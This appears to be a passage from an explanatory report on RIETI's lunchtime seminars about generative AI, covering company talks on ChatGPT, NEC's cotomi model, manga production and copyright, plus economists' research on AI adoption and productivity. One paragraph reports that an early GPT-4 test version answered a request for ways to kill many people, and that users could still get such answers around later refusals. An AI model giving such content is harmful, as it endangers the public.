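# RIETI's Brown Bag Lunch Seminars on Generative AI, AI Governance and Economic Security

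## How the seminars work and what RIETI publishes from them

The Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI) is a Japanese government policy institute. Its Brown Bag Lunch (BBL) seminars are lunchtime talks of about an hour in which an expert presents and then takes questions. Most deal with trade, energy, wages or foreign policy. Between June 2023 and June 2026, sixteen seminars had AI in the title. Their speakers included a manga artist, a historian of the chip industry, several economists, and engineers and managers from Microsoft, NEC and the internet company CyberAgent.

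### RIETI and the ministry

The government set up RIETI on 1 April 2001 as an incorporated administrative agency, a public body with its own management that does work for the state. RIETI works with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) more than with any other ministry. In RIETI's Japanese annual report for the year to March 2024, *アニュアルレポート 2023/4 -2024/3*, Fukao Kyoji (surname first), then its new chairman, traced the institute back to a research institute of METI's predecessor. RIETI had just made contributing to policy its most important mission, and Fukao suggested that this might count as a return to its origins.

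RIETI and METI work closely together in practice. According to RIETI's *Annual Report April 2024*, which covers the following year, the institute's research directors and executives began regular discussions with METI's bureaus, and official papers and other reports drew on RIETI research in 86 cases. Staff also move between the two bodies. Ikeyama Shigetoshi joined the ministry in 1990, ran its Hokkaido bureau, moved to RIETI in 2022, became its vice chairman, and was a deputy director-general at METI by July 2025. On becoming a RIETI director in 2023, Ikeyama described the institute as neutral, objective and independent of the state.

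The seminars let officials meet people they want to hear from, though RIETI's research may well be independent. RIETI (2023) describes the series as bringing Japanese and foreign experts into discussion with policy officials, academics, business people, journalists and diplomats. METI officials served as commentators in ten of the sixteen AI sessions, responding to the speaker before the audience did. RIETI's annual report for fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025) also lists six BBL seminars and one opinion exchange for policymakers. Three of the seminar speakers worked in AI: Izaki Takeshi of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Mouri Masataka of CyberAgent, and Etoh Minoru, an Osaka University professor who spoke on generative and physical AI.

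### One session, from invitation to record

The session of 14 June 2023, on ChatGPT in companies, makes a good example because RIETI published both slides and a written summary.

RIETI first publishes an invitation. One such invitation, *Societal Impacts of Generative AI and Strategic Approaches to the AI Era* (2023), published nearly seven weeks ahead, announces a free online session in Japanese, from 12:15 to 13:15 on a Monday, and includes a short career history of the speaker. By then, RIETI held nearly all its sessions online (54 of 56 in fiscal 2023).

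Tanahashi Nobukatsu, an AI specialist at Microsoft Japan, spoke on 14 June. The moderator, Kido Fuyuko, was a consulting fellow, RIETI's term for someone who takes part in its research while working elsewhere. Kido worked at two public research bodies. The session had no commentator, unlike fourteen of the sixteen AI sessions. Yamana Hayato, a computer scientist at Waseda University, was the commentator on 31 July. The hour-long seminars end with questions from the audience.

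Tanahashi's (棚橋, 2023) *エンタープライズにおける ChatGPT* ("ChatGPT in the enterprise") is a Japanese slide deck. The public file has 41 slides, numbered up to 50 with nine numbers missing. A three-page written summary of the talk appeared in the autumn 2023 issue of *RIETI Highlight*, the institute's quarterly magazine. It begins with an editor's introduction, followed by the talk as continuous prose under headings, and then five questions with answers. It omits the questioners' names, so readers cannot tell whether an official, an executive or a journalist asked each question.

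The slides and the summary are best read together because each contains material missing from the other. The slides name four corporate groups that were introducing or testing chatbots for their staff and link to the companies' announcements, but the summary mentions none of the four. Near the end, a slide shows the size of Asian economies without any written argument, and the summary adds Tanahashi's remark about Japan's place among them.

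### What a reader can obtain

RIETI offers selected transcripts and handouts on its *BBL Seminars* page and says it posts videos on its YouTube channel after each event. At the end of March 2024, the channel had 6,580 subscribers. Its recordings and live streams, which include much more than BBL seminars, had drawn about 156,000 views over the year.

How much of this a foreign reader can follow depends on the language of the talk. The English archive, RIETI's *Past BBL Reports and Summaries*, has one page for each fiscal year. For the twelve of the sixteen AI sessions that were in Japanese, it lists only the date, the title, the participants' names and posts, and the language. A session's own English page can add nothing to that, as with RIETI's *Research and Development in Generative AI and its Future Direction* (2024), the page for a talk by Hanazawa Ken of NEC.

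RIETI usually publishes more from sessions in English. RIETI's *Quantifying the Effect of AI Invention on Productivity* (2026), on a talk by Lee Branstetter, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, includes an abstract, and a companion page has handouts and separate videos of the talk and the discussion. The archive also links to slides and videos for talks by two other economists, Richard Baldwin of the business school IMD and Jong-Wha Lee of Korea University. It lists no materials for the fourth English-language session, by the historian Chris Miller.

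Every company speaker on AI spoke in Japanese. Someone who reads only English can watch three economists at length, but will find little more than titles for the talks from Microsoft, NEC and CyberAgent. They can't tell what Mouri argued from a title such as "Business Transformation: Implementing AI in society".

Two further limits apply in either language. RIETI marks some sessions "NOT for Quotation", including the 6 September 2023 session by Sakurai Taiki of Salamander Pictures on AI in anime production. Its title and participants are public, but nobody should cite what they said. RIETI says it also holds closed-door BBL seminars, so the public archive may be incomplete.

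Readers can easily confuse the seminars with RIETI's other output on the same subjects:

- **Symposiums** are larger events, often with a partner. On 18 March 2024 RIETI and Tohoku University held one on how generative AI will change the economy and society, which took up ethical and legal questions and the need for careful governance. RIETI counted 70 public symposiums and similar events in fiscal 2023, separately from the BBL sessions.
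- **Columns** are signed opinion or commentary. The magazine issue with the ChatGPT summary also has a column by Hirono Ayako, a consulting fellow, on why the economist Daron Acemoglu is wary of AI development. Acemoglu did not speak at a BBL seminar in these years. RIETI also sends out such pieces in its English newsletter, including one on AI and society in November 2023.
- **Research papers** go through more checking. RIETI's researchers discuss a plan at a workshop before the project starts and present a full draft at a review meeting before publication. The institute issued 191 papers in fiscal 2023. It describes no such steps for a BBL talk, where the speaker answers for the content.

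### How many sessions dealt with AI

A repeatable way to count the AI sessions is to include each one whose English title contains "AI" or "GenAI", or names a generative AI product. Only the ChatGPT session qualifies by product name.

| Fiscal year (April to March) | Sessions in the English archive | Sessions with AI in the title | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 56 | 6 | 11% |
| 2024 | 47 | 4 | 9% |
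| 2025 | 60 | 4 | 7% |
| 2026, to 19 November | 33 | 2 | 6% |

The share falls gradually, but the numbers are so small that one or two extra talks would erase the trend. No session in April or May 2023 qualifies, though a talk on 14 April by Managi Shunsuke of Kyushu University, about digital technology and social problems, comes closest. The rule also undercounts, since it leaves out Izaki's NVIDIA talk of November 2024 and a session on 13 November 2026 by Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group on technology competition between the United States and China.

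None of the 196 English titles mentions AI regulation, AI safety or AI governance. This finding holds only for the English archive, because the Japanese titles can differ. For example, the ChatGPT session's plain Japanese title became "The New Era of ChatGPT in the Enterprise Arena" in English. Sessions can also cover topics that their titles don't mention. RIETI's summary of the ChatGPT session has a section on managing AI's falsehoods and misuse.

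The choice of speakers changed more clearly than the number of sessions. Eight of the sixteen sessions belonged to the DX Series, a digital transformation strand that RIETI ran with METI's digital office. The size of the series is uncertain, because for fiscal 2023 the Japanese annual report counts five DX sessions and the English archive labels six. Company speakers gave seven of the eleven AI sessions up to April 2025, Etoh gave two, and the manga artist Ozawa Takahiro and Baldwin gave one each. The fiscal 2024 archive still lists Hanazawa and Mouri alongside Baldwin. The last DX entry is the talk on 25 April 2025 by Matsushita Yasuyuki of Microsoft Research Asia in Tokyo.

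After that, RIETI lists three more AI sessions for fiscal 2025, all by economists: Fukao on Japan's industrial structure in 2040, Lee on Korean growth, and Konishi Yoko on how accounting software users have adopted generative AI. Konishi also had a post at the research institute of Money Forward, a software company, so some connection to business remained. For fiscal 2026, RIETI lists Miller on AI supply chains and Branstetter on AI patents and productivity. No engineer or product manager has given a talk with AI in its title since Matsushita.

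RIETI gives no reason for the change in its archive. Kido moderated nine of the first eleven AI sessions, including every one in the DX Series, and does not appear in the archive after April 2025. The company talks may have ended as much because Kido left the programme as because RIETI or METI took a new view of AI. Economic security was not a new topic for either, since they had started a joint seminar series on it in September 2023.

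### Japan's AI policy

The speakers addressed a country that has relied largely on soft law for AI, meaning guidance without legal penalties. The main change came in 2025, when the Diet passed the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies. The act aims first at promotion and sets no fines for companies. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the science and technology minister, Kiuchi Minoru, told the government's AI Strategy Council on 2 June that the bill followed the council's interim report of February 2025. The council then discussed the next steps in AI policy and the AI chapter of that year's innovation strategy. Industrial support has continued alongside the act. In October 2025, *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* ("Securing the competitiveness of Japan's AI industry, and AI safety"), by Tsuruoka (鶴岡, 2025),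 an official in METI's AI industry office, began with competitiveness. Japan's deficit in digital trade had reached 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, and Tsuruoka warned that complete dependence on foreign AI could widen it. METI's response includes GENIAC, a programme running since February 2024 that helps Japanese developers of generative AI obtain computing power, work with owners of data and meet one another.

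## Company and technical speakers on generative AI and its rules

Written summaries or full sets of slides cover three of the company talks almost point by point. One speaker worked at Microsoft Japan, which sold access to OpenAI's models. Another was a manager at NEC, which had built its own model, and the third was a manga artist who used chatbots and image generators in an ongoing series. For most of the other speakers, the record gives only a name, a position and the title of the talk.

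### ChatGPT as Tanahashi explained it

Tanahashi began the talk of 14 June 2023 by describing ChatGPT as a function that takes an input and returns a result, according to RIETI's summary. It has no memory and no store of texts to look things up in. It seems to remember a conversation only because the application around it keeps a copy. Tanahashi compared it to a head that can calculate but not remember, with no hands or feet to fetch information.

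It was a very large head. GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Running it reportedly took 700 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors, or four bytes for each parameter. The model sat in a cloud service, and a company's question reached it in four steps:

1. The user types a question into an application.
2. The application builds a prompt around the question, which is the full instruction to the model.
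3. The application sends the prompt through an API (application programming interface), a gateway that lets one program use another.
4. The model generates a response, which travels back through the API to the application and the user's screen.

Under OpenAI's terms at the time, Tanahashi said, the company would not reuse data sent through the API, but it made no such promise for data typed into the free ChatGPT website. Tanahashi thought this was normal for a cloud business, which protects paying customers' data and may reuse what free users enter. An employee who pasted a client's document into the free website therefore had weaker confidentiality protection than a colleague who used the firm's own API-based chatbot, even if the same model answered both.

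Much of this is now out of date. Tanahashi's account of the terms applies to June 2023, so a company today has to read the current terms of the specific service it uses. ChatGPT can now search the web and carry details from one conversation to another, whereas the version Tanahashi described had no information from after September 2021. GPT-4, which impressed Tanahashi because it was about 14% more accurate in Japanese than ChatGPT was in English, is now several generations old.

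Tanahashi's account of ReAct has held up better. In ReAct, the model reasons about what to do next, the application carries out that step, such as a search, and the result goes back to the model for another round. Tanahashi said that enough rounds could in theory solve a task of any complexity, and that such a system might one day drive cars or run factories. Tanahashi also said that good prompts reduce ChatGPT's falsehoods but never eliminate them. One false step can spoil the later ones, so adding rounds may not work as well in practice.

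Tanahashi expected that over the next five to ten years models would do more of this work without a separate application. Tanahashi guessed that OpenAI was holding back from letting its models act on their own initiative because this would be dangerous, and said that ethics, restraint by AI companies and social agreement would be necessary. AI agents that choose and carry out their own steps have since become ordinary products.

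### Should a company retrain the model?

Companies kept asking Microsoft for their own ChatGPT. The usual method had been fine-tuning, or training a model further on the customer's data. Tanahashi advised against it, saying ChatGPT was already so refined that further training would bring a poor return on the money.

The better course was to leave the model unchanged and edit the prompt. In the example in RIETI's summary, a tax assistant application tells the model to answer questions about Japanese tax using only facts from the sources supplied. A search tool called a retriever then picks the relevant passages out of several hundred pages of tax guidance and adds them to the prompt. The model answers as if it had already known the material. A manufacturer could do the same with the know-how of its veteran technicians, so that younger staff could ask the model about it.

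Fifteen months later, on 5 September 2024, Hanazawa (2024) made almost the reverse case for NEC in *生成AIの研究開発と今後の方向性* ("Research and development in generative AI and its future direction"), presenting fine-tuning as a strength of cotomi, NEC's own language model. The lighter version of cotomi can run on a customer's own machines, so confidential data stays on site, and further training can fit the model to medicine or call-centre work. Hanazawa thought ChatGPT was hard to use with sensitive information because it was available only as an online service.

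The two speakers' views are partly compatible, because Tanahashi was discussing a huge general model that customers rent and Hanazawa a smaller one that they can keep. Hanazawa also warned that the first stage of training determines most of a model's abilities and that later stages rarely transform it, which supports part of Tanahashi's case. But each speaker recommended what their employer sold. NEC (2023) was aiming for about 50 billion yen in sales from generative AI over three years. An official who heard only one of the talks would have had a one-sided view of fine-tuning.

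NEC's performance figures reflect the same interest. Hanazawa said that cotomi roughly matched ChatGPT's quality at ten times the speed. The quality score came from a single set of Japanese questions. To measure speed, NEC ran cotomi on two of its own A100 processors but used OpenAI's models through their online service, where network delays and other customers' traffic can slow a response. The speed result helps a buyer choose between the two services, but it is much weaker evidence of which model is faster on equal hardware.

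### How NEC built its model, and why

Hanazawa's slides are also the fullest technical account among the company talks. NEC announced a generative AI model for the Japanese market in July 2023 and began offering it to customers that month. The company built its own models using what Hanazawa called textbook methods, with a good deal of trial and error. In the first stage, pretraining, a model with random settings processes a vast amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. Hanazawa illustrated this with the opening of Natsume Soseki's novel *I Am a Cat*, in which the cat has no name yet. Before training, the model continues the sentence with gibberish, but afterward it finishes it correctly.

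A developer with a fixed amount of computing time has to choose between a bigger model and more text, because training time depends roughly on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. A model with 140 billion parameters trained on 0.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about as long to train as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, but the smaller model performs better. It has 20 tokens for each parameter, a ratio that Hanazawa took from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

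Even a model with 70 billion parameters can be too large to run once it is trained. Developers had therefore started to choose a manageable size first and then train the model on all the text they had, well past the 20-to-1 ratio. Hanazawa saw two limits to this approach: small models hold fewer facts and handle fewer languages, and good text runs out. A developer can use the same text about four times before repeating it stops helping.

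Pretraining gives a model knowledge and the ability to continue a sentence, but the model may still fail to follow a request to answer within a hundred characters. NEC next trained cotomi on pairs of prompts and good answers, which adds to what the model can do. Alignment, the next step, uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Hanazawa said its purpose is to train the model not to do some things it is able to do, such as producing unethical material, and to say so when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Hanazawa also warned against making first place on a public ranking the goal, because users may want something that the ranking does not measure.

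Foreign rivals spend vastly more than the Japanese company, but Hanazawa argued that language models are a source of knowledge, so Japan needs models rooted in its own language, culture and common sense, for economic security among other reasons. Hanazawa added that people master a tool only if they know enough to build it from scratch. Hanazawa also wanted continued exchange with North America on technology and with Europe on regulation.

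Tanahashi had made a similar argument in 2023, under the name "AI security". Japan had the second-largest economy in Asia but, in Tanahashi's judgement, ranked lower in its use of AI, and one neighbour had been building a model in its own language for two years. Tanahashi's main worry was dependence rather than poor Japanese, since ChatGPT could already speak Kansai dialect and had learned about Japanese culture. Japan had been lucky that OpenAI supported Japanese at all, and would have fallen behind the world if it had not. The argument carries a little more weight from a Microsoft employee than from NEC, which had a domestic model to sell, although a cloud company can also benefit from domestic models by renting computers to their developers.

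Hanazawa ended with a list of unsolved problems, including computing power and the electricity for it, data specific to Japan, and evaluation methods that push model development in the right direction. Hanazawa wanted the industry to settle where companies should cooperate and where they should compete. The requests for computing power and data closely match what METI's GENIAC programme had offered since February 2024.

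### What the speakers learned from using AI

People inside a company can see which tasks staff give to an AI system, where it fails and what precautions staff take. They are less able to say how much AI helps companies in general, because they usually describe their own successes and have no similar group without AI to compare with.

NEC's figures should be read with this in mind. Hanazawa reported a 40% cut in operators' work at contact centres, where the system transcribes and summarises calls. A tool that drafts medical records from conversations between doctors and patients was estimated to save 116 hours a year, based on watching people at work. Hanazawa also said that tens of thousands of NEC's employees routinely used generative AI at work. NEC's *生成 AI をビジネスの武器に* (2025) ("Making generative AI a business weapon") gives about 56,000 registered users, but some may rarely log in. Hanazawa's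 less flattering remarks are probably more reliable. Hanazawa said that only some benefits had appeared after about a year, and that work with anything other than text still had a long way to go.

Mizuno Takashi spoke as the head of Fast Doctor, a medical services company founded to cut unnecessary ambulance journeys by 30%. Mizuno's (水野, 2023) *医療領域における生成系AIの活用可能性と課題* ("Uses and problems of generative AI in medicine"), from the session of 12 July 2023, starts with two examples of automation. The staff time needed to send out a PCR test result had fallen from 900 seconds to none, and the time needed to register a case in HER-SYS, the government's Covid-19 reporting system, from 600 seconds to 10. Ordinary software can do both jobs, and neither involves diagnosis. The rest of Mizuno's programme covered applications of language models in medicine and the obstacles to adopting them.

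The most detailed account by a user is Ozawa's (小沢, 2024) *漫画制作における生成AI活用の現状* ("The current use of generative AI in manga production"), from the session of 8 March 2024. Ozawa Takahiro writes the stories for the manga duo Ume and was an executive director of the Japan Cartoonists Association. Ozawa brought the image generator Midjourney into the duo's work in 2022 and thought this might be the first such use in commercial manga.

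The chatbot's best-known fault is that it makes up plausible falsehoods. This makes it a poor reference source, but Ozawa saw it as close to an advantage for writing fiction. One of Ume's stories is set in a Hokkaido that the Soviet Union has occupied for ten years, and Ozawa needed to know whether the characters could send an ordinary telegram. It was more important for the answer to feel real to readers than to be true. Ozawa also built an "AI editor" that asks one question at a time and presses for detail. It follows a plan for the first three chapters because many publishers judge a new series on those.

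Pictures were harder because generated backgrounds rarely matched what Ozawa wanted or the duo's drawing style, and readers have time to notice mistakes in a still image. For important scenes, the AI saved Ume's staff a trip to take photographs, but they still traced the generated picture by hand. They replaced meaningless lettering, corrected details from the wrong period and hid faults in the perspective.

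Ozawa did not expect AI to take manga artists' jobs in the short or medium term, and did not know what would happen in the long term. Assistants were already scarce, and Ozawa estimated that artists almost never draw more than half of a page themselves. Critics had called assistants, photocopiers and digital drawing cheating when each was new. Ozawa's account of AI's failures is easier to trust because Ozawa was not selling an AI model, but Ozawa was a keen early user and not a typical manga artist.

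### Sessions with a thinner record

Etoh Minoru is the only speaker who gave two of the AI talks. According to RIETI's invitation to the first, he worked at Panasonic and the mobile operator NTT Docomo, where he also ran investment businesses, before becoming a professor at Osaka University in 2017. He had founded a machine translation company and was interested in consulting for Japanese companies on digital change. He therefore knew the industry from the inside, and may have had a commercial interest in how fast it developed.

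Etoh gave his first talk, "Societal Impacts of Generative AI and Strategic Approaches to the AI Era", on 31 July 2023, with a computer scientist as commentator. His second, on 20 February 2025, was "The World Transformed by Generative AI and Physical AI", with a METI official as commentator, according to RIETI. Physical AI refers to systems that sense and act in the physical world, such as robots. Etoh also commented on Ozawa's manga session in March 2024.

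The archive says less about the remaining company talks:

- Hashimoto Taiichi, research director of RevComm, spoke on 25 January 2024 about AI that analyses voices, as RIETI records.
- Izaki Takeshi, a senior director at NVIDIA, presented the company as an "accelerated computing platform" business on 27 November 2024.
- Mouri Masataka, who managed CyberAgent's AI Creative Division, spoke on 13 December 2024 about business transformation and putting AI to use in society.
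- Matsushita Yasuyuki, senior director of Microsoft Research Asia in Tokyo, spoke on 25 April 2025 under the title "AI Development for the Benefit of Mankind", as RIETI records.

Two METI officials commented on most of the later sessions. Watanabe Takuya, who directed the ministry's software and information services strategy office, responded to Hanazawa, Izaki and Mouri. Uchida Ryoji, director of its IT Innovation Division, responded to Etoh's second talk and to Matsushita. RIETI's English archive does not include the text of their comments, so it does not show how the ministry answered NEC's case for a domestic model.

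### What the speakers said about rules

The English archive has no BBL session expressly on AI rules or ethics. The closest was probably one on 1 March 2024 about the regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies try out new technology before the ordinary rules have been updated for it. The session's title does not mention AI, and RIETI lists the speakers as Nakahara Hirohiko of the Cabinet Secretariat and Shii Taihei of Startbahn. The speakers on generative AI dealt with rules as part of their own work.

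On **data protection**, Tanahashi proposed going beyond careful contracts by having Japanese people create open data with privacy protection built in. AI companies around the world were building systems that read or transcribe Japanese using data that foreigners had collected, which Tanahashi found unhealthy, especially in a country that values privacy. Hanazawa listed customers' worries about privacy and confidential information among NEC's main problems. The proposed solutions were transparency about training data and a model on the customer's own premises, which was also an NEC product. NEC had set rules for itself, adopting a policy on AI and human rights in April 2019 and issuing guidance on ChatGPT in April 2023, the month before it opened its internal AI service to the whole domestic group.

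Ozawa spent much more of the talk on copyright. Japanese law treats training an AI system separately from publishing its output. Ozawa interpreted Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act as allowing training, because it permits using a work when the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. The article also excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright holder, but Ozawa's slide did not include this limit. Ozawa saw selling data trained on another artist's style as a grey area and expected the courts to settle it.

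A generated picture infringes copyright only if it is both similar to an earlier work and derived from it. Ozawa mainly feared accidental matches. One example was a sheet of technology company logos, made from a prompt that did not contain the word "Apple". Ozawa recommended running an image search, which may reveal a similar picture, and saving prompts, source images and settings, which help to show where a new picture came from. Ozawa called these precautions realistic but not complete protection.

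Celsys, which makes the drawing software Clip Studio Paint, promised to leave out image generators that concerned its users. Ozawa said some artists did not want a tool of unknown origin even if it broke no law, and others feared that people would suspect them of using AI merely because they used the software. The illustration site pixiv instead said it would act against harmful conduct whether the person responsible had used AI or drawn by hand.

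METI was working on the same uncertainty. Its *コンテンツ産業における先端的技術活用に関する調査* (2024) ("Survey on the use of advanced technology in the content industries") reports a view that unclear rules and risks were among the obstacles to commercial use. The ministry set out legal issues and responses to them, along with model uses for advertising, anime and games.

Developers also face contractual limits. Teaching a model to answer well takes a great many good examples, and the cheapest source is often a stronger model. Hanazawa said that developers may generate some of these examples with AI but are prohibited from copying GPT-4's answers to train their own model. A foreign supplier's terms can therefore restrict how a Japanese company builds a domestic alternative.

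Tanahashi said that an early test version of GPT-4, asked how to kill many people for one dollar, offered some examples. OpenAI adjusted the model, and the public version refused, but he said determined users could still get what they wanted by other routes. Microsoft added filters to catch harmful prompts and answers, but a company could apply to have them removed, along with the system for detecting abuse. According to RIETI's summary, Microsoft would then keep no trace of what that company had done.

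This was awkward for a Microsoft employee to tell officials and business people, which makes it more believable. Removing the filters may suit a customer with very confidential data, but nobody outside the company can then check how it uses the model. Tanahashi pointed out that the Financial Services Agency and the Bank of Japan inspect banks, while almost nothing similar existed for AI. Tanahashi wanted Japan to build an audit system and expected that companies would have to account for their use of AI. The summary does not say who would carry out the audits, or who would pay if an AI system caused harm.

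Ozawa put responsibility on the person who uses the tool. When AI can produce endless versions of a character or a logo, someone still has to choose one and answer for it, and Ozawa thought "choice and responsibility" would be the last part of creative work left to people. An artist whose name alone is on the cover, and whose staff redraw the backgrounds by hand, can work this way. This is harder in a company where tens of thousands of employees use a chatbot, and Tanahashi's proposal for outside audits fits that case better.

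## Economists on AI, productivity and work

Between December 2024 and June 2026, five economists presented RIETI with broader evidence than the company speakers' accounts of their own staff. They studied who uses AI, who invents it and how much it increases what people produce. These questions need separate evidence because a firm can pay for ChatGPT without inventing anything, or hold hundreds of AI patents without producing more.

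### How many people and firms use generative AI

On 26 March 2026, Konishi Yoko, a RIETI fellow and University of Tsukuba professor, presented two sets of data. Konishi's slides, *クラウド会計×5万人調査でみる生成AI活用の実態* ("Generative AI use in cloud accounting data and a survey of 50,000 people") (小西, 2026), begin with about 87,000 companies that had linked a bank account, credit card or electronic money to Money Forward's accounting software. Konishi could use these links to see when a company paid for a stand-alone AI service such as ChatGPT or Claude between January 2022 and June 2025.

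By June 2025, 40.0% of information and communications companies were paying for such a service, compared with 15.5% of manufacturers and 5.9% of transport companies. The average across all twelve industries, weighted by number of companies, was about 20%. First payments clustered in early 2023 in every industry, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Construction, transport and healthcare had a larger cluster in early 2025.

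In the discussion paper behind these results, Konishi and Kubo (2026) tested how spending on stand-alone AI in each industry related to the other software companies paid for. It rose with the use of design and programming tools but fell with the use of office suites and communication software. Konishi and Kubo suggest that many companies don't need a separate AI subscription because office software now has AI built in. But they counted the image generator Midjourney as a design tool and the AI coding tool Cursor as a programming tool, so part of the link with design and programming tools may be between two kinds of AI spending.

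Payment records miss free accounts and built-in AI features. Service and technology firms also make up a larger share of Money Forward's customers than of Japanese business as a whole, while manufacturers and builders make up a smaller share. The records do not measure whether a company produced more, a question Konishi and Kubo left for later research.

To study individuals, Konishi used a survey carried out with the research company Intage Research in January 2026. Its 51,824 respondents were chosen to match the population by age, sex, region, employment and income. They reported whether they knew of and used generative AI, when they had started, where they used it, which services they used and for what. Of these respondents, 20,257 (about 39%) had used it at work, 23,264 (about 45%) had used it privately and 3,831 (about 7%) paid for private use. Morikawa's *Macroeconomic Impact of Artificial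 Intelligence on Productivity* (2024) found that 8.3% of Japanese workers used AI in their jobs in 2024. The surveys differ, so the gap between that figure and 39% does not precisely measure growth in use at work.

Konishi also asked how much people leave to the AI. Among about 25,000 users, 47.4% consulted it when writing but did the thinking themselves, 36.1% wrote together with it, and 16.1% used its text unchanged. Konishi concluded that policy should shift from getting people to start using AI to helping them decide what to delegate to it. Otherwise, a new gap could open between everyone else and those who can pay for good tools and know how to delegate to them.

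### Branstetter on firms that invent AI

Lee Branstetter's session on 1 June 2026 dealt with a much smaller group, firms that patent AI inventions in the United States. Baviskar, Branstetter and colleagues, in *Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity*, searched about 7.3 million US patents from 1990 to 2024 in four steps:

1. People labelled about 2,000 patents by hand as AI or not AI.
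2. The team tested a range of language models on those labels and chose the best two, PaECTER and Google's Gemma 3.
3. With people checking the labels, it used Gemma to build a larger training set of 22,000 patents.
4. It retrained PaECTER on the larger set and used both models to label the rest.

The number of AI patents counted depends heavily on the confidence level the team requires. For patents up to 2018, one count gave 52,896 at 95% confidence and 146,952 at 70%. Nagaoka Sadao, the RIETI programme director who commented on the talk, asked how to check such labels against conventional searches. The Japan Patent Office had searched by classification codes and keywords, and its results showed a broadly similar pattern over time.

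The team then linked the patents to confidential Census Bureau records covering nearly all US firms. According to RIETI's summary, labour productivity rose by 23% to 27% and total factor productivity by just over 8% at firms that began patenting AI. Doubling a firm's stock of AI patents was associated with a productivity increase of 6% to 15%.

The 8% figure is the better guide to what the inventions themselves may add. The team measured labour productivity as revenue per employee, which also rises when a firm buys more machinery or outsources work. Total factor productivity is the output that extra labour and capital do not explain. But the team's Census figures for this measure come from surveys of manufacturers, so they may not apply to services.

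To get closer to cause and effect, the team matched each new AI inventor with a firm of similar size, age, industry, payroll and patenting activity. The inventors began to pull ahead one or two years after filing, and the gap reached nearly 30% within five years. According to RIETI's announcement, data on listed companies showed that the inventors were not already pulling ahead before their first AI patent, which makes it less likely that they were just faster-growing firms. But a company may start patenting AI just as it hires better managers or opens a new laboratory, and matching on size and industry does not account for those changes.

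Nagaoka similarly objected that other patents and research spending could explain some of the gain. Branstetter replied that checks not shown in the talk controlled for research spending, and that earlier work comparing AI patents with other patents gave consistent results.

Patents also miss much invention. Hedge funds hire many computer scientists but patent nothing, and an employee may improve a procedure with a well-written prompt that no patent records. Branstetter knew of no conventional data that could capture this. To study elite AI talent, the team is tracking the former students of about 2,000 leading AI scientists. It preliminarily estimates that employing such people raises a listed firm's total factor productivity by 7% to 13%.

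Japanese inventors rank second in US AI patents, and Sony and Toyota each hold more of these patents than Facebook. A questioner asked why this was not raising Japan's productivity. Branstetter said that young US companies had been best at turning AI science into products, while IBM, with the most AI patents of any firm studied, had struggled. He recommended making it easier for people with ideas to find money and staff outside established companies. He based this advice on examples such as OpenAI rather than on the productivity estimates, and the team has not yet extended its analysis to Japanese firms.

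### Baldwin on office work across borders

The trade economist Richard Baldwin was more interested in where people work. Baldwin (2024), in *The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization*, argued on 18 December 2024 that generative AI would move office work abroad:

1. World goods exports have fallen as a share of output since 2008, but services exports have not. Business services that people can deliver online are growing fastest.
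2. Online workers in rich countries tend to be more productive than those elsewhere, but also much more expensive.
3. Generative AI helps the least skilled most because, in Baldwin's phrase, it is "trained on the best and given to the rest".
4. The gap in quality therefore shrinks while the gap in pay remains, so foreign workers become better value.
5. Instant speech translation will lower the language barrier too, and companies will hire more office staff abroad.

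For the third step, Baldwin cited a study of about 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. ChatGPT cut the time they needed by 25% and raised the quality of their work by 40% on average, and the weakest consultants gained the most. But it made the consultants' work worse on business problems that needed reflection.

Baldwin had also run an experiment, then unpublished, with Michael Wade. Baldwin's slides, *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation*, describe how 100 American and 100 South African online workers drafted an email, devised an advertisement and analysed sales figures, with half of each group using AI. The Americans scored higher on every task, with or without AI, but AI narrowed the gap each time. The researchers then paid other Americans to guess which answers came from a US worker. The guesses were right about 60% of the time for answers written without AI, but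 little better than chance for answers written with it.

The scores are good evidence that the gap narrowed on these three tasks. The guessing test is weaker evidence, because random guesses would have been right about half the time. The experiment did not let employers hire anyone, so the expected rise in offshoring is still a forecast.

Baldwin did not expect many job losses, because office work always has unfinished tasks and compromises made to meet a deadline, and people would use the time saved to do better work. Imazato Kazuyuki, director of METI's human resource policy division, wanted more debate about whether AI would stay in a supporting role or automate whole services. Imazato also saw a tension in the argument, since more remote work for developing countries could mean less for people in rich ones, causing unrest and tighter regulation, and called for internationally harmonised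 rules. Automation could still be welcome in Japan, where the working-age population will fall to about two-thirds of its current level by 2050, according to *「The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization」Comments* (Imazato, 2024).

Baldwin's answer was mainly about automation. When law firms began searching documents electronically, they hired fewer young lawyers to read them but more staff without law degrees. Baldwin, who disclaimed expertise, thought the EU's AI rules seemed reasonable because far more people use AI than develop it. On offshoring, Baldwin told another questioner that trade in services had so far caused no political backlash. Imazato's worry still seems justified, because if AI makes a South African a better substitute for an American, the American can lose work without any job being automated.

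### Fukao's projection for Japan in 2040

On 11 December 2025, RIETI's chairman, Fukao Kyoji, presented a projection for 100 industries that RIETI had built with METI for the ministry's industrial strategy. Fukao's (深尾, 2025) *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計* ("Advances in AI and robotics and estimates of the industrial structure in 2040") assumes brisk investment, in line with government and business targets. One of these targets, in METI's *2040年の産業構造・就業構造の推計* (2025) ("Estimates of the industrial and employment structure in 2040"), is 135 trillion yen of business investment a year by fiscal 2030. The results therefore describe what could happen if Japan meets its investment goals.

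The estimate of automation began in autumn 2024 with a survey of leading scientists and engineers, 13 of whom gave valid responses. They judged how well AI and robots could perform on 53 skills, abilities and job characteristics in 2024, 2030 and 2040. A skill level counted as achievable only if a company with about 500 employees could install the technology within a year and save more than it cost.

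Fukao's team then compared those levels with the needs of 504 occupations:

automation risk = Σ m × d(s − m) ÷ Σ m

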